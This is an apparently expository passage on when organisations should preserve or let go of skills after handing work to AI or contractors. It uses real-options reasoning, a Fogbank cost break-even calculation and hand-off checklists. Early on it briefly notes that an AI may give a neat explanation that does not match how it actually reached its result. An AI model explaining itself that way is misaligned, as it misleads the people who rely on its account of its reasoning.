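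An AI that has learned from people at work may do better. The assistant in the customer-support study may have passed on some habits of the best workers that nobody had put in a manual. But it is hard to show that novices keep what they gain once the AI is gone, and the consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues did not keep it.

An organisation may want to take work back from an AI because the AI has failed, the supplier has withdrawn it or people have stopped trusting it. In each case, the organisation would also lose the AI as a means of teaching people the job. An AI may also use a method that people could not follow at a useful speed, or give a neat explanation that does not match how it reached the result.

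It would be safer to test the AI as a teacher while the organisation still has someone with the skill. The AI could train a few beginners, who would then do the work without it, and the skilled person could judge both the lessons and the results. After the last skilled person leaves, beginners may have only the AI to tell them whether it taught them correctly.

### Why restart costs favour waiting

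In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that when closing and reopening are expensive and the future is uncertain, a firm that starts to lose money should wait to close until conditions are clearly bad. Once closed, it should wait to reopen until conditions are clearly good, even if it could make a profit sooner.

Suppose a factory will lose $3 million this year, and reopening it after a closure would cost $20 million. Next year demand is equally likely to recover for good or stay bad for good. Closing now would save $3 million but create an even chance of having to spend $20 million to reopen, an expected cost of $10 million. The owner should therefore keep the factory open for another year to see whether demand recovers.

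Now suppose the factory is already closed. Reopening it would earn $3 million this year, but there is an even chance that demand will collapse next year and the $20 million spent on reopening will be wasted. Waiting is again better, even though the factory would be profitable today.

Mothballing is a middle course, in which the owner stops work but pays for upkeep to make a restart cheaper. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of oil tankers, which owners can lay up in a harbour when there is too little work. Laying up a tanker makes sense only if the upkeep and restart together cost little enough compared with scrapping the ship and buying another when trade recovers.

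Know-how is harder to keep in reserve than a ship, because people leave and suppliers close. A restart may therefore become more expensive while the owner waits. This gives the owner more reason to delay a closure, since the lost know-how will be hard to recover, and less reason to delay a reopening, since the last people who know the process might be gone in another year.

### A break-even calculation

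Suppose keeping a capability costs $2 million a year, and losing it would add $69 million to the cost of a restart, the same amount as the Fogbank overrun. Keeping it pays if the yearly chance of needing it is more than

2 ÷ 69 = 2.9%

or about 3 per cent. At exactly that chance, the organisation would wait 34 or 35 years on average and spend $69 million in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on how much of the $69 million would have been saved by keeping the skill, since not all of it came from lost know-how. If keeping the skill had saved only the $22 million that NNSA spent on solving the production problems, the yearly chance would have to be more than 9 per cent. The saving might have been even smaller, because the former staff did not know about the impurity.

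The $2 million is an assumption and is probably low. At RAND's price for F-22 staff, it would pay for about six people, with nothing left for a plant. Even a small team that regularly made test batches, as NNSA's pilot plant did for a few years, would need equipment, materials and safety staff. If the real cost were $10 million a year, the yearly chance of a restart would have to be more than about 14 per cent for a saving of $69 million to justify it.

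The calculation also omits what the Navy spent on its old warheads while it waited and the value of having the product on time, which makes it too pessimistic. If a hospital or an air force could not do without the product, the damage from a delay might be many times the extra cost of the restart, and paying to keep the capability could be right even if it would almost certainly never be used.

The calculation also treats each year separately, but the payments have to continue. An organisation that pays for ten years and then stops may lose nearly everything it was paying for as the staff disperse. Paying $2 million a year from the end of Fogbank production in 1989 until the new plant opened in about 2006 would have cost $34 million, which would have been worthwhile if it had prevented about half of the overrun. But in 1989 nobody was planning to refurbish the W76, so a manager's honest estimate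 of the yearly chance might well have been below 3 per cent.

### What to ask before approving a hand-off

Before approving a hand-off, a manager should have a list of the people who can do the work without retraining. It should cover each skill separately, including those from earlier hand-offs, and show when each person expects to retire or is likely to leave. The total number of experts is not much use, because ten people may all know the same step while nobody knows the next. Somebody should also find out which suppliers and machines the work depends on, and whether a restart would need a contractor's help.

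The list should also include when each person last did the work unaided. Someone who supervised a machine last week may not have done the task for years. Looking at people's actual work is better than asking how confident they feel.

The best check is a trial reversal, in which the people who would have to take the work back do it for a while without the machine or the contractor. They should use real cases, including some difficult ones, and someone outside the team should check the results. If a mistake could hurt someone, they can use a simulator or past cases instead. A trial on the day before the hand-off shows mainly that the old staff are still there, so the organisation should repeat it every year or two, and after any important change in staff or equipment.

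A manager needs to know how long a restart may take and how long the organisation could manage without the process. If a factory would need two years to restart and has six months of stock, it needs more stock, another supplier or a production line kept running at a low rate. The organisation should agree in advance what it will do if the restart time grows too long or too few people still know the process. Otherwise each new manager may inherit a slightly worse position and accept it as normal.

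### When to let a skill go

It is right to let a skill go if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of keeping it. This is often true when a better method has replaced it and the old one would not be a useful backup. For example, once NASA had chosen to use blocks for its heat shield, it had little reason to keep a team filling cells by hand unless it thought it might have to go back.

Letting a skill lapse is also reasonable when other people still practise it and would be free to teach it or sell the product, or when a competent beginner could relearn the work from the records before the delay did much harm. A town can fairly safely stop collecting its own rubbish, but a country takes a greater risk when it relies on one foreign supplier for a material its army needs, even if that supplier is cheap and reliable today.

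An organisation may also have to let some skills go to keep others properly. A team of six, for example, can maintain one difficult process much better than it can maintain five. An organisation that lets a skill go should say so, and its emergency plan should no longer rely on a quick return to the old process. It can still keep the drawings, the samples and perhaps the special tools, because they usually cost little to store and will help a later team that has to start again.
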